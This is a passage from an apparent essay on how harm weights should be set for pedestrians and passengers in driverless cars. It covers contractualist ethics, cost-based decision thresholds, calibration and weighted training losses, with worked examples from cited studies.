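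The theory gives pedestrians less support in the case of the three braking policies than one might expect. Moving from late to early braking adds 2 in 100,000 to each passenger's annual risk and takes 1 in 100,000 off each pedestrian's. If an ex ante complaint is measured by how much a person loses by the change, passengers have the larger complaint, which favours late braking. If it is measured by the total risk a person is left with, pedestrians have the larger complaint, which favours hair-trigger braking. Ex post, every policy seriously injures people in both groups, so the gravest complaints are equal. The encyclopedia describes a way to break such ties by cancelling equal complaints against each other and seeing whose remain. This would again favour late braking, which causes seven injuries while the other policies cause eight or nine.

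Both views also have awkward results in other cases. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a field where a hundred labourers are about to work and one will certainly strike a buried mine. You could clear the mine, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Each labourer's risk is 1%, so ex ante each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there. By the same reasoning, a slightly smoother ride could justify a pedestrian's death if enough pedestrians shared the risk beforehand.

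The ex post view faces a problem when we must choose between two vaccines for a million children who will otherwise die. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyses a leg in each. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Most people would choose the second for their own child, but on the ex post view the thousand or so who die have the gravest complaint, so the view seems to require the first vaccine. It would also seem to forbid aviation if falling debris will foreseeably maim someone who never flies. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016), if a theory usually forbids driving, most philosophers would take that as proof that the theory is wrong. Scanlon began with the ex post view and later endorsed the ex ante one. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people end up with and the risks they have to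 live under.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint for objective chance, but not for mere ignorance. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If the misses fall at random, each pedestrian faces a small objective risk. If the detector nearly always misses people in wheelchairs, their risk is large, and the average looks small only because nobody has checked who the thousand pedestrians are. On this view, a wheelchair user shouldn't have to discount her complaint at all, which is a strong reason to look for such groups before setting a weight for pedestrians.

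Chatbots raise a related conflict between helping the people at highest risk and preventing the most harm. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 1% chance of serious harm and a million others each have a 0.01% chance. The expected number of cases is 10 in the small group and 100 in the large group. On the ex ante view, which compares people's complaints by the risk each faces beforehand, each person in the small group has a complaint a hundred times as large, although a safeguard for the large group might prevent far more harm. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that the ex ante view matches people's intuitions in many cases like this, but perhaps not all.

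Some people will be injured even when the weights are well chosen, and Endörfer argues that society owes them compensation. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to falling aeroplane debris. Ten million people live under the flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. If an arm is worth a million dollars, ex ante reasoning would support paying each resident about one dollar in advance, but that would not compensate Jeb for his injury. Similarly, a company that justifies its weights by the low risk to each pedestrian must still work out what it owes a pedestrian its car hits.

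### Who creates the danger, and who had a choice

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson distinguishes five meanings of "risk", one of which is a statistical expectation, roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. That number is the same whether the person at risk caused the danger, agreed to it or knew nothing about it. Many people think these facts matter, and these facts are the best reason to give a pedestrian's harm extra weight when she is no poorer or sicker than the passenger.

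Kauppinen argues that it matters who creates the danger. Three students leaving a party race each other home and leap over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver cannot stop, and can avoid them only by swerving into Sven, who is walking on the footpath. Minimising deaths would mean hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, since the students' recklessness is the only reason anyone has to be hit. He reaches the opposite verdict about three marathon runners who followed misleading signs onto an open road, because they had no way of knowing.

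The difference, he argues, is that the students are liable, meaning they have lost their usual right not to suffer this harm. People are liable if they chose to act, could have known that the act might create a dangerous situation, and had a reasonable alternative. They need not deserve the harm or even be blameworthy. Kauppinen applies this to Jerry, whose well-maintained driverless car goes out of control and must either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with him inside. Jerry chose to put a heavy machine on the road and Janey did nothing comparable, so by default the car should put more of the risk on Jerry.

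Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that someone like Jerry did the same as every other user and was unlucky. Kauppinen accepts that this clears Jerry of blame but denies that Janey should therefore bear the risk. He also cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who compares the user to a manager who shares responsibility for work that others carry out. Jerry can't excuse himself by saying he would have been driving anyway, since a careful human driver would also be liable to a low degree.

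The argument covers most passengers but not all. A child in the back seat didn't choose the trip, and someone on the way to hospital may have had no reasonable alternative. Kauppinen himself excuses a driver rushing a heart-attack patient there. A car cannot reliably identify these exceptions, so giving all passengers lower weight by default would sometimes be unfair.

A weight is also a clumsy way to express slight liability. If the two crashes are equally dangerous, giving Janey a weight of 1.1 sends the car into the ravine every time, just as a weight of 10 would. Kauppinen suggests that the car could choose at random instead, perhaps with a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. Weights can reflect small differences in responsibility only where the risks vary by degrees, as they do over many ordinary trips.

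The worry that extra protection will invite recklessness is also based on liability. Kauppinen notes that if a moral code ignored responsibility, people would have less incentive to avoid creating danger. Pedestrians who knew that every car would brake for them might step out more often. He makes this prediction about behaviour as part of a philosophical argument, without data. The objection seems weak against better detection, since a pedestrian can't see a training weight and still risks her life if the car fails. It is stronger against a car that visibly gives way every time. Giving reckless individuals less weight would not work in either case, because Kauppinen doubts that present or near-future cars can tell students racing for fun from runners who are lost.

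A separate reason to give pedestrians' harm extra weight is that passengers benefit from the trip. Endörfer focuses on activities that benefit one group and expose another only to risk, because the second group most needs a justification in those cases. Pedestrians who never ride in driverless cars are close to being such a group, although they benefit if the car replaces a more dangerous human driver. This reason weakens as more pedestrians become passengers, and disappears if everyone rides and walks equally.

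Consent and self-protection matter because people have reason to want their own choices to affect what happens to them. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a city that must remove hazardous waste. Officials put up barriers and warn everyone to stay indoors, but the warnings make one resident curious, and she climbs over the barriers and damages her lungs. Scanlon thinks the burden is hers because the city gave her a good enough opportunity to avoid it. Passengers have a similar opportunity if the company tells them the risk and they can travel another way. Pedestrians can look before crossing, but they cannot choose whether to share the street.

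For chatbots, these grounds count against extra weight, since at-risk users usually opened the app themselves and hoped to benefit from it. The case for extra weight then rests more on how badly off they are and whether they can protect themselves. Scanlon's critics point out that the chance to choose had no value for the curious resident and left her worse off. The same applies to a disclaimer that a chatbot is not a therapist, if the user's crisis stops her from acting on it.

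Extra protection can also insult the people it is meant for. Under contractualism, a person may object to what a principle implies about her as well as to its effect on her well-being. Someone who mentions a bad week and gets a crisis script may reasonably resent being treated as unable to cope. Training weights largely avoid this problem in driving, since a car can learn to detect wheelchairs well without labelling anyone as fragile. A chatbot has to vary its responses to be useful, but it can respond to the message, such as a question about a lethal dose, without classifying the person as vulnerable.

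### Should passengers come first?

Some people would give the passenger extra weight instead. A parent may protect her own child before a stranger's, and Kauppinen allows that such special obligations can override his rule about shifting risk. He also leaves open whether a driver whose car is hurtling towards a sunbather must steer into a ravine to save him, because morality may not require people to give up their own lives. A company might claim to act on the passenger's behalf, as a lawyer does for a client.

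The comparison fails when protecting one person shifts risk to another. A lawyer may argue harder for her client but may not frame a bystander, and a company may fit better airbags but may not aim the car at a pedestrian. Kauppinen replies that the programmer is a third party whose own life is not at stake. He would also refuse users a setting that guarantees their own survival, because they would be accepting only a minute chance of dying in a rare accident, which is much less to ask than certain death. A contract between the company and its customer cannot override the claims of a pedestrian who never signed it.

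Commercial pressure could still lead a company to favour its passengers, but that wouldn't justify doing so. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) gives reasons to doubt that firms would comply with an ethical restriction that cut their profits, since they typically base decisions on what consumers want.

A better defence of partial cars, which favour their passengers, is that they might save more lives because more people would buy them. Suppose human drivers cause 5 passenger and 10 pedestrian injuries a year. If everyone used a driverless car, an impartial one would cause 1 passenger and 6 pedestrian injuries, and a partial one would cause 0.5 and 7. If everyone would buy the partial car but only half would buy the impartial one, selling the impartial car would leave 3 passengers and 8 pedestrians injured. Both groups would be better off with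 the partial car, so even pedestrians should want the company to sell it.

This argument doesn't depend on a passenger's injury mattering more than anyone else's. The extra weight is treated as a disadvantage worth accepting for the sake of sales, and the size of that disadvantage depends on how buyers behave. With these figures, pedestrians do better with the impartial car once more than 75% of people would buy it, although the partial car leads to fewer injuries overall until about 94% would buy the impartial one. A company that relies on the argument should therefore be able to show that its customers would refuse an impartial car. If the law required every manufacturer to make impartial cars, buyers could no longer switch to a more partial rival, and they could avoid the impartial car only by continuing to drive themselves.

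## Setting decision thresholds by the cost of each mistake

A company that has chosen its harm weights can apply them without retraining the model. Most models output a probability, such as a 5% chance that the shape ahead is a pedestrian, and a separate step turns that probability into an action. The decision threshold is the probability above which the system acts as if something is present. Lowering it for pedestrians is an easy way to make a car more cautious around them. The right threshold depends on how much harm results from missing a pedestrian and how much results from reacting to one who isn't there.

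### Braking on a 5% chance

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold from expected cost. Suppose a detector puts the probability of a pedestrian at p. If the car brakes, it makes a mistake only when nobody is there, so the expected cost of braking is (1 − p) × C(false positive). If it drives on, it makes a mistake only when somebody is there, so the expected cost of driving on is p × C(false negative). Braking is at least as good when

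(1 − p) × C(false positive) ≤ p × C(false negative)

and solving for p gives

p ≥ C(false positive) / (C(false positive) + C(false negative))

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, missing a pedestrian does 100, and missing a car does 10. The vehicle should then brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above 1/101 (about 1%) or the probability of a car is above 1/11 (about 9%). At a probability of 5%, braking has an expected harm of 0.95 in either case. Driving on has an expected harm of 5 for a possible pedestrian and 0.5 for a possible car, so the vehicle should brake only for the possible pedestrian.

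In 19 cases out of 20, the pedestrian in this example isn't there. Elkan points out that acting on the less likely possibility can be rational, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The derivation assigns no cost to correct decisions, although braking for a real pedestrian also jolts the passengers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that a developer can account for this by subtracting the cost of the right decision from the cost of the wrong one. If stopping for a real pedestrian costs 1 and hitting her costs 100, the adjusted cost of a miss is 99.

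The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 1 and 100 give the same threshold as costs of $5,000 and $500,000. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one missed pedestrian, but doesn't have to put a price on a life.

### More than two classes

A real system has to choose among many labels, and a cost matrix lists the cost of mistaking each label for another. To find the expected cost of choosing a label, the system multiplies the probability of each possible true label by the cost of that mistake, then adds the results. For example, a patch of an image might have a 90% probability of being road, 8% of being a car and 2% of being a person.

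| Label chosen | Cost if truly road | Cost if truly a car | Cost if truly a person | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 10 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 20 | 1.3 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

"Person" has the lowest expected loss here, although it is the label least likely to be true. Mistaking a person for a car has a loss of 20 rather than 100 because the vehicle would still try to avoid a car.

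Only relative costs matter in a larger matrix too, but that removes just one number from the list. Six classes need 30 costs, one for each possible mistake, and nineteen classes need 342. A careless entry can also make a label useless. Elkan's general test is that a label is never needed if some other label costs no more for every true class. For example, if mistaking a car for a person cost nothing, and "person" cost no more than "car" for every other true class, the system would never need to report a car.

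### One network, three sets of costs

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, seem to have been the first to show directly how much these costs matter for driving. They took a network trained to label every pixel of a street scene, ran it on images from Cityscapes, a standard collection of such scenes, and changed only the cost matrix that turns its probabilities into labels.

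Their "altruistic" matrix is designed to protect other people. The penalty is 1,000 for labelling a person as road and 1 for labelling road as a person, so if those were the only two possibilities, the network would report a person once the probability reached 0.1%. The "egoistic" matrix is designed to protect only the passenger, for whom a building is more dangerous to hit than a pedestrian. The penalty is 1,000 for labelling a building as a person and 1 for the reverse, so between those two labels, the network would report a person only once the probability reached 99.9%. The third matrix gives every confusion the same penalty, so the network picks the most probable label.

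The table gives results for people in the part of the image where the road usually lies. The last two columns give the same results per 1,000 pixels that really show people.

| Cost matrix | Recall | Precision | Pixels missed | Pixels falsely labelled as people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.8% | 41.1% | 2 | about 1,430 |
| Equal costs | 95.0% | 89.9% | 50 | about 107 |
| Egoistic | 70.1% | 93.9% | 299 | about 46 |

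Moving from equal costs to the altruistic matrix makes the network detect 48 more pixels of real people but also adds about 1,320 false ones, or 27 false pixels for each real one. This is worthwhile for anyone who thinks missing a pixel of a person is more than 27 times as bad as falsely detecting one. On the pavement, the egoistic matrix lowers recall to 54.8%, so the network misses nearly half of the area that people occupy.

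These are shares of pixels, and missing 5% of the pixels is much less serious than missing one pedestrian in twenty. With equal costs, the network mostly missed small parts of people who were partly hidden, for example behind cars. Chan and colleagues describe the altruistic and egoistic matrices as ad hoc. They filled the matrices with powers of ten, without using injury data, and did not test how a car would drive using the resulting labels. The experiment is good evidence that the costs can greatly change the labels a network assigns, but it doesn't show which costs a developer should use.

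It also shows that protecting one class can make the labels for another much worse. Under the altruistic matrix, precision for buildings in the road region fell from 81.0% to 22.6%.

The same group had already tried frequency weights in *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (2019). The weights cut the share of segments the network missed entirely from 36% to 17% but produced many more false detections. *MetaFusion* (2019), a follow-up, describes the same trade-off.

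Later work has applied the rule to other tasks, but without separate costs for people. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 to a robot that strays from its path, 5 to a near miss and 25 to a collision, and describes the ratio as "a reasonable engineering judgement". The collision cost depends on how close the robot gets to an obstacle, regardless of what the obstacle is.

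*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies Elkan's rule to YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. A user chooses how many false alarms, N, to accept for each avoided miss, and the system keeps a detection if its estimated probability is at least 1/(1 + N). If N is 10, the threshold is 9.1%. This small student project hasn't yet run its main experiments, and it uses the same ratio for people and vehicles.

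Its preliminary results still give some idea of how many false alarms a cautious threshold produces. Taylor and colleagues first set thresholds so that the detector would miss no more than about 20% of objects in each type of weather. This produced between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image in daytime fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night. A car can't brake for that many false alarms, so no threshold would make this detector both cautious and usable at night. The detector also never proposed 11–18% of the objects, and even the lowest threshold can't recover those.

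### Equal costs as a moral choice

Choosing the most probable label still involves a moral judgment about how bad each mistake is. By Elkan's rule, a threshold of t is right only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 50% therefore makes sense only if overlooking a pedestrian is exactly as bad as braking for nobody. YOLOv8's default threshold is a score of 0.25, which would treat a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm if its scores were accurate probabilities.

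Standard performance measures also imply ratios. Taylor and colleagues calculated that tuning their detector for the best F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, means accepting about 1.8 false alarms per avoided miss. Engineers who tune for F1 have probably never considered whether that ratio is right for pedestrians.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgments as part of their work, and that if they ignore these judgments, they still make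 them, but haphazardly.

The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that this risk arises well before scientists reach a conclusion, when they choose a method, classify data and interpret the results. One of her examples is the significance level in animal tests of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms about cancer but misses more real effects, and which balance is better depends partly on how each error would affect people.

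Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the argument to models that sort cases into two classes. The training data can't determine the costs of a false positive and a false negative, so modellers must set them using social values. A bank that wants to grow will penalise rejecting a good customer, while a bank that wants security will penalise accepting a bad one, so the two will build different models from the same records. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the point to test scores. If a contest to predict people's life outcomes yields poor scores, wrongly concluding that lives are unpredictable could make social policy less effective, while wrongly concluding that they are predictable could encourage harmful automated decisions.

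Equal costs need a justification like any other costs, even when they are a default. An engineer who never thought about the matter may be excused for not having made a moral choice, but the pedestrian faces the same risk whether or not anyone chose the default, and anyone who has read this argument can no longer plead ignorance. Equal costs may be quite reasonable for telling a wall from a fence, but it is hard to think of a justification for them when telling a pedestrian from empty road.

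Refusing to trade people's safety against anything else doesn't give a usable threshold either. Chan and colleagues mention a German ethics commission's principle that protecting individuals comes before all other utilitarian considerations, which someone might read as forbidding a network ever to mistake a human for another object. Taken literally, this makes the cost of a miss infinite and the threshold zero, so the car would stop for everything, including empty road.

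### Could the model just report the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's assumption that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses. If a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus, a doctor may find the probability too low for vaccinating a child, while a vet may find it high enough for a monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Jeffrey thinks the scientist should report the probability and let each user apply their own values.

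A pedestrian detector in a driving system is more useful if it reports a probability, because several actions depend on its output. Suppose hitting a pedestrian costs 100, a needless emergency stop costs 5 and needlessly slowing down costs 0.1. Slowing down halves the harm if someone is there, and an emergency stop prevents it entirely. The car should then drive on if the probability of a pedestrian is below about 0.2%, slow down between 0.2% and 9%, and stop above 9%. A detector that reports only "person" or "no person" doesn't give enough information to choose among all three. The motion-planning software also has data on the car's speed and whether a lorry is close behind, so it can estimate the costs better than the detector can.

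But Jeffrey's defence doesn't apply to a perception system that passes on only hard labels. Chan and colleagues describe picking the most probable class as by far the most common practice in deep learning. If the network outputs "road" for a patch with a 5% chance of being a person, the planner never receives the 5% figure. The perception team has then accepted a hypothesis, in Rudner's sense, for every later decision.

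Passing on probabilities helps, but it doesn't remove all the earlier choices. Taylor and colleagues' detector discards anything with a score below 0.1% and keeps at most 300 boxes per image before any cost-based rule is applied. Someone also had to choose the training images and the list of classes. Douglas raises this objection to Jeffrey, arguing that scientists take risks at early stages that the eventual decision-makers never hear about, so they can't leave all the weighing to others. She adds that people tend to treat scientists' statements as authoritative, which makes scientists partly responsible for the foreseeable effects of being wrong.

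Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's proposal and raised a different objection, that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replies that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, though he admits that the objection is weighty and that his view has great practical difficulties. Douglas's objection matters more for cars, since it points to particular choices that an engineer can inspect and change. If developers follow Jeffrey as far as they can, they will put the harm weights in the planner, and another team in the same company will have to make the moral choice.

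### When the probabilities are wrong

Elkan's rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the cases to which a model assigns a probability of 5% turn out to be real. A model can rank cases well without being calibrated. Elkan notes that one common type of classifier usually puts cases in the right order but gives them probabilities much too close to 0 or 1.

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical example. A missed disease counts as a loss of 2 and a false alarm as a loss of 1, so the threshold for flagging a patient is a risk of one third. For patients whose true risk is 40%, flagging has an expected loss of 0.6 and not flagging has an expected loss of 0.8. An overconfident model estimates their risk at 23%, so it doesn't flag them despite the lower threshold.

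In driving, poor calibration has the same effect as changing the harm weight. Taylor and colleagues' probabilities were accurate on ordinary driving images, but in fog, 17% of the detections near the 9.1% cutoff were real. The system was therefore dropping objects with almost a one-in-six chance of being there. The cutoff was set to accept 10 false alarms per avoided miss, but a true threshold of 17% accepts only about 5, so the weight on misses was unintentionally halved in fog. Similarly, if a detector reports half the true probability for wheelchair users, then at low probabilities it gives them about half the weight of other pedestrians, even if the cost matrix weights both groups equally.

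Weighted training can cause the opposite error. If developers count each pedestrian example ten times in training, the model's probabilities for pedestrians will tend to be too high, and a true 1% may come out at around 9%. Adding a 1% threshold would then count the harm twice, and the car would brake at a true probability of about 0.1%. Elkan recommends avoiding this by training on the data as they are and accounting for harm only when making decisions. He also gives a formula for correcting the probabilities of a model trained on data with a different mix of classes.

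A developer who doesn't trust the model's probabilities can try many thresholds on cases with known answers and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng explain that this requires only that the model rank cases accurately. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, does this for bank loans, where accepting a bad customer costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. Elkan's formula gives a threshold of 1/6, or about 17%. The search chose 2%, which reduced the total cost on new customers to 134, from 232 at the usual 50% threshold.

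When the search used the same customers to train the model and choose the threshold, it selected 28% instead of 2%. The method also needs enough examples of the costly error, but dangerous situations are rare. Among 1,000 detections with a true probability of 1%, only about 10 are real, and chance alone could easily make that 5 or 15. A threshold chosen on clear days may also fail in other conditions. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, a model whose threshold kept misses within 20% by day missed 28–36% of objects at night.

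Sometimes no probability is credible, for instance when a car meets an object unlike anything in its training data. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses this situation, which economists call ambiguity. One option is the maximin rule, which Jeffrey considers too pessimistic in general but suitable in some circumstances, though he regrets that nobody has said which. Rawls's three conditions are a reasonable answer. A car that can't tell what is in its lane, and loses only a few seconds by slowing down, comes close to meeting them.

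### False alarms hurt people too

A needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision, but Chan and colleagues regard it as much less serious than overlooking a person. This is plausible for a single stop, but they don't support it with injury data, and a low threshold can cause many stops.

A developer could estimate the ratio from the chance that each mistake leads to an injury. Suppose a missed pedestrian is seriously injured one time in 20, because the detector usually gets another look or the pedestrian steps back, while a needless emergency stop seriously injures someone one time in 2,000. A miss is then 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is about 1%. In dense traffic, a needless stop might injure someone one time in 200. The ratio would then be 10 and the threshold about 9%, so a 5% signal would no longer justify an emergency stop. These rates are invented, but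 a company could estimate real ones from test driving, simulations and crash records, and combine them with estimates of how severe each injury would be.

The harm from a false alarm varies from moment to moment. Elkan allows for such variation in a banking example, where the loss from approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. In a car, one fixed threshold for detecting pedestrians would make the car brake too readily with a lorry close behind or not readily enough on an empty street.

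Frequent false alarms can also lead a company to switch the protection off, as Uber did with emergency braking on its test cars before one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018. A milder remedy is to wait until a signal has lasted for several images before braking. But a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a delay of that length also trades some of the pedestrian's safety for fewer false alarms.

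The people hurt by false alarms may have moral claims of their own. If pedestrians get a priority weight of 2 because they never consented to the risk, the weighted harm of missing one rises from 100 to 200, and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%. But if the people injured by needless stops are those in the vehicle behind, who never consented either, applying the same weight to them doubles the weighted harm of a false alarm, and the threshold returns to 1%.

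## Weighting errors during training

A low threshold makes a car act on weak evidence of a pedestrian, but it can't recover objects that the detector never proposed. Developers who weight errors during training hope to change what the model learns to recognise. Researchers have measured only small gains for pedestrians in danger, and the error weights can stop having any effect after long training.

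### What a weight does to each training step

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For a real pedestrian, the loss is 2.3 when p = 0.1 and 0.1 when p = 0.9. The model converts a raw score into p, and each training step pushes a real pedestrian's score up with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Multiplying the loss by a weight of 10 makes each push ten times as strong.

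The effect of weighting is easiest to see when the model can't tell cases apart. Suppose 1,000 blurry shapes look identical to it and 50 of them are pedestrians, so it has to give every shape the same probability of being a pedestrian. Without weights, training settles at 5%, where the upward push on the score from the 50 pedestrians (50 × 0.95 = 47.5) equals the downward push from the other 950 shapes (950 × 0.05 = 47.5). If each pedestrian counts ten times, training settles at about 34%. This makes the model more likely to report a pedestrian, as a lower threshold would, but no better at telling the shapes apart.

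A weight can have a larger effect than this if it changes which features the network learns. If the outline of a wheelchair helps with only a few examples, ordinary training may never develop a feature for it, but training with a heavy weight on those examples might.

Resampling has a similar effect to weighting. Showing the model each pedestrian ten times as often has the same average effect on training as a weight of 10. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) describes detectors that train on batches with, for instance, one object for every three patches of background, and compares this ratio to an implicit weight. Developers can also balance the data by discarding common examples, which loses information but sometimes works when weighting doesn't.

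### Focusing on hard examples

Lin and colleagues worked on detectors that check about 100,000 locations in every image, nearly all of which contain only background. If such a detector gives each background patch a 99% probability of being background, but gives each of ten real objects only a 10% probability of being an object, the loss is just 0.01 per background patch. The background losses still total about 1,000, compared with 23 for the ten objects. Training would then mostly push the background probabilities slightly above 99%.

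The focal loss shrinks the contribution of examples that the model already gets right:

FL = −α(1 − p)^γ ln p

Here α is an ordinary class weight, and γ sets how strongly the loss favours hard examples. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. With this value and without α, the background's total loss in the example falls from about 1,000 to 0.1, while the objects' total falls only from 23 to 19.

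The factor (1 − p)^γ depends only on how well the model predicts each example. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb and one standing 60 metres away get the same factor if the detector is equally sure of both. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) also accounts for the danger each pedestrian is in.

### A higher weight for pedestrians in danger

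Lyssenko and colleagues give every pedestrian a criticality score, κ, between 0 and 1. Criticality is how much safety depends on detecting a particular object at a particular moment. Their score combines two parts:

κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3

The distance part is κ_d = 1 − (d/d_max)², where d_max is the distance beyond which a pedestrian no longer counts as relevant. Someone at half that distance scores 0.75. The collision part, κ_c, uses the same curve but replaces distance with the earliest time at which the car and the pedestrian could collide, considering everywhere each could be by then. The collision part counts double because it takes movement into account. Distance is included because the collision part alone could rate a pedestrian right in front of a slow car as safe, since the car can't get far in the next few seconds.

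The safety-adapted loss replaces the exponent γ with γ − κ:

FL_κ = −α(1 − p)^(γ − κ) ln p

Compared with the ordinary focal loss, criticality multiplies a pedestrian's loss by (1 − p)^(−κ). The table gives this multiplier for γ = 2 and κ = 1, and how strongly the loss pushes the pedestrian's score, leaving out α.

| Probability given to the pedestrian | Multiplier on the loss | Push under focal loss | Push under safety-adapted loss |
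|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.019 |

The formula gives the largest boost to pedestrians whom the detector already recognises well. For a pedestrian it has almost entirely missed, the loss rises by about 11%, but its slope flattens slightly, so the push towards detecting her falls by 8%. That makes the formula an odd choice for reducing missed detections, since an ordinary weight of 3 would triple the push at every probability. The formula does help with borderline cases, and it keeps the push from fading as soon as the detector is fairly sure of a critical pedestrian.

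Lyssenko and colleagues trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on front-camera images from nuScenes. They counted a pedestrian as critical if she was within 20 metres of the car and could collide with it within 1.7 seconds, roughly the time the car might need to brake from the city speed limit. Recall for critical pedestrians rose from 0.881 to 0.906 with RetinaNet and from 0.918 to 0.950 with FCOS. Only 159 pedestrians in the test images were critical, so RetinaNet detected about four more of them and FCOS about five more.

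| Critical pedestrians found, out of 159 | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Focal loss, γ = 1 | Safety-adapted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 140 | 143 | 144 |
| FCOS | 146 | 132 | 151 |

The middle column shows the results of lowering the exponent for every object, whatever its criticality. RetinaNet trained this way finds almost as many critical pedestrians as it does with the safety-adapted loss, so the evidence for using criticality comes mainly from FCOS. Chance is also a concern, because recall measured on 159 people can easily be off by two percentage points. However, FCOS improved on critical pedestrians at every level of visibility, including mostly hidden ones, which is better than expected from the formula.

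Average precision fell only slightly, from 0.441 to 0.440 for RetinaNet and from 0.476 to 0.474 for FCOS. RetinaNet's recall for non-critical pedestrians fell from 0.441 to 0.433, so it missed at least 25 more of them while finding four more critical ones. That seems worthwhile, since the car will usually have another chance to detect someone far away. A score based on distance alone did as well as the full score at finding critical pedestrians, but it lowered precision from 0.778 to 0.721 for RetinaNet and from 0.322 to 0.291 for FCOS.

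The criticality score reflects how soon a collision could happen, not how severe it would be, and it is the same for a child and an adult in the same position. Lyssenko and colleagues set κ to 0 for cars, however close they are, so their loss includes an unstated judgement that only danger to pedestrians deserves extra weight.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead weights errors about where an object is. Placing a lorry's rear a metre too far away is more dangerous than placing it a metre too close, so the paper's loss gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car, in proportion to (distance to the object's centre / distance to the part)^α. With α = 4, if a lorry's centre is 10 metres ahead and its rear is 7 metres ahead, the rear gets a weight of (10/7)⁴, or about 4.2. The front, at 13 metres, gets about 0.35.

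Adding this loss to SparseDrive, a model that learns detection and path planning together, lowered the collision rate of its planned paths from 0.111% to 0.078%, but also lowered the standard detection score from 52.4 to 51.5. Both results are averages over ten training runs. The lower collision rate is stronger evidence than a change in recall because it concerns what the car would do. However, the loss treats the near side of a lorry and the near side of a pedestrian alike, and the collision rate doesn't show who would have been hit.

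### Better detection or more alarms?

A weight can raise recall without improving the model's ability to tell danger from safety, as with the blurry shapes. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, the robot study that assigned costs of 1 to a path deviation, 5 to a near miss and 25 to a collision, allows a partial check for this. Its training weight is 1 + 2c, where c is the cost, so a collision gets a weight of 51, a near miss 11 and a normal moment 1.

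With logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary between classes, the weights raised recall for near misses from 85.1% to 98.5% and false alarms from 14.3% to 33.3% of safe moments. A standard measure of how well the model ranks dangerous moments above safe ones fell slightly, from 0.943 to 0.934. The weights therefore seem mainly to have made the model more cautious. The study also tried weights that grow with speed, closeness to obstacles and sensor noise. These raised recall to 99.8%, with false alarms in half of all safe moments, but at the same false-alarm rate, recall was 98.6% with the growing weights and 98.4% with the fixed ones. The study has no similar comparison between weighting and moving the threshold, which would show more directly what the weights add.

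The main simulation contained no collisions, so the weight of 51 was never applied. In a smaller simulation with a clumsier robot, 108 of 600 runs ended in a collision. The fixed weights raised recall for collisions from 85.0% to 96.6%, and false alarms from 23.5% to 41.3%. The growing weights raised recall to 98.4%, but the model gave a false alarm in 80% of safe moments.

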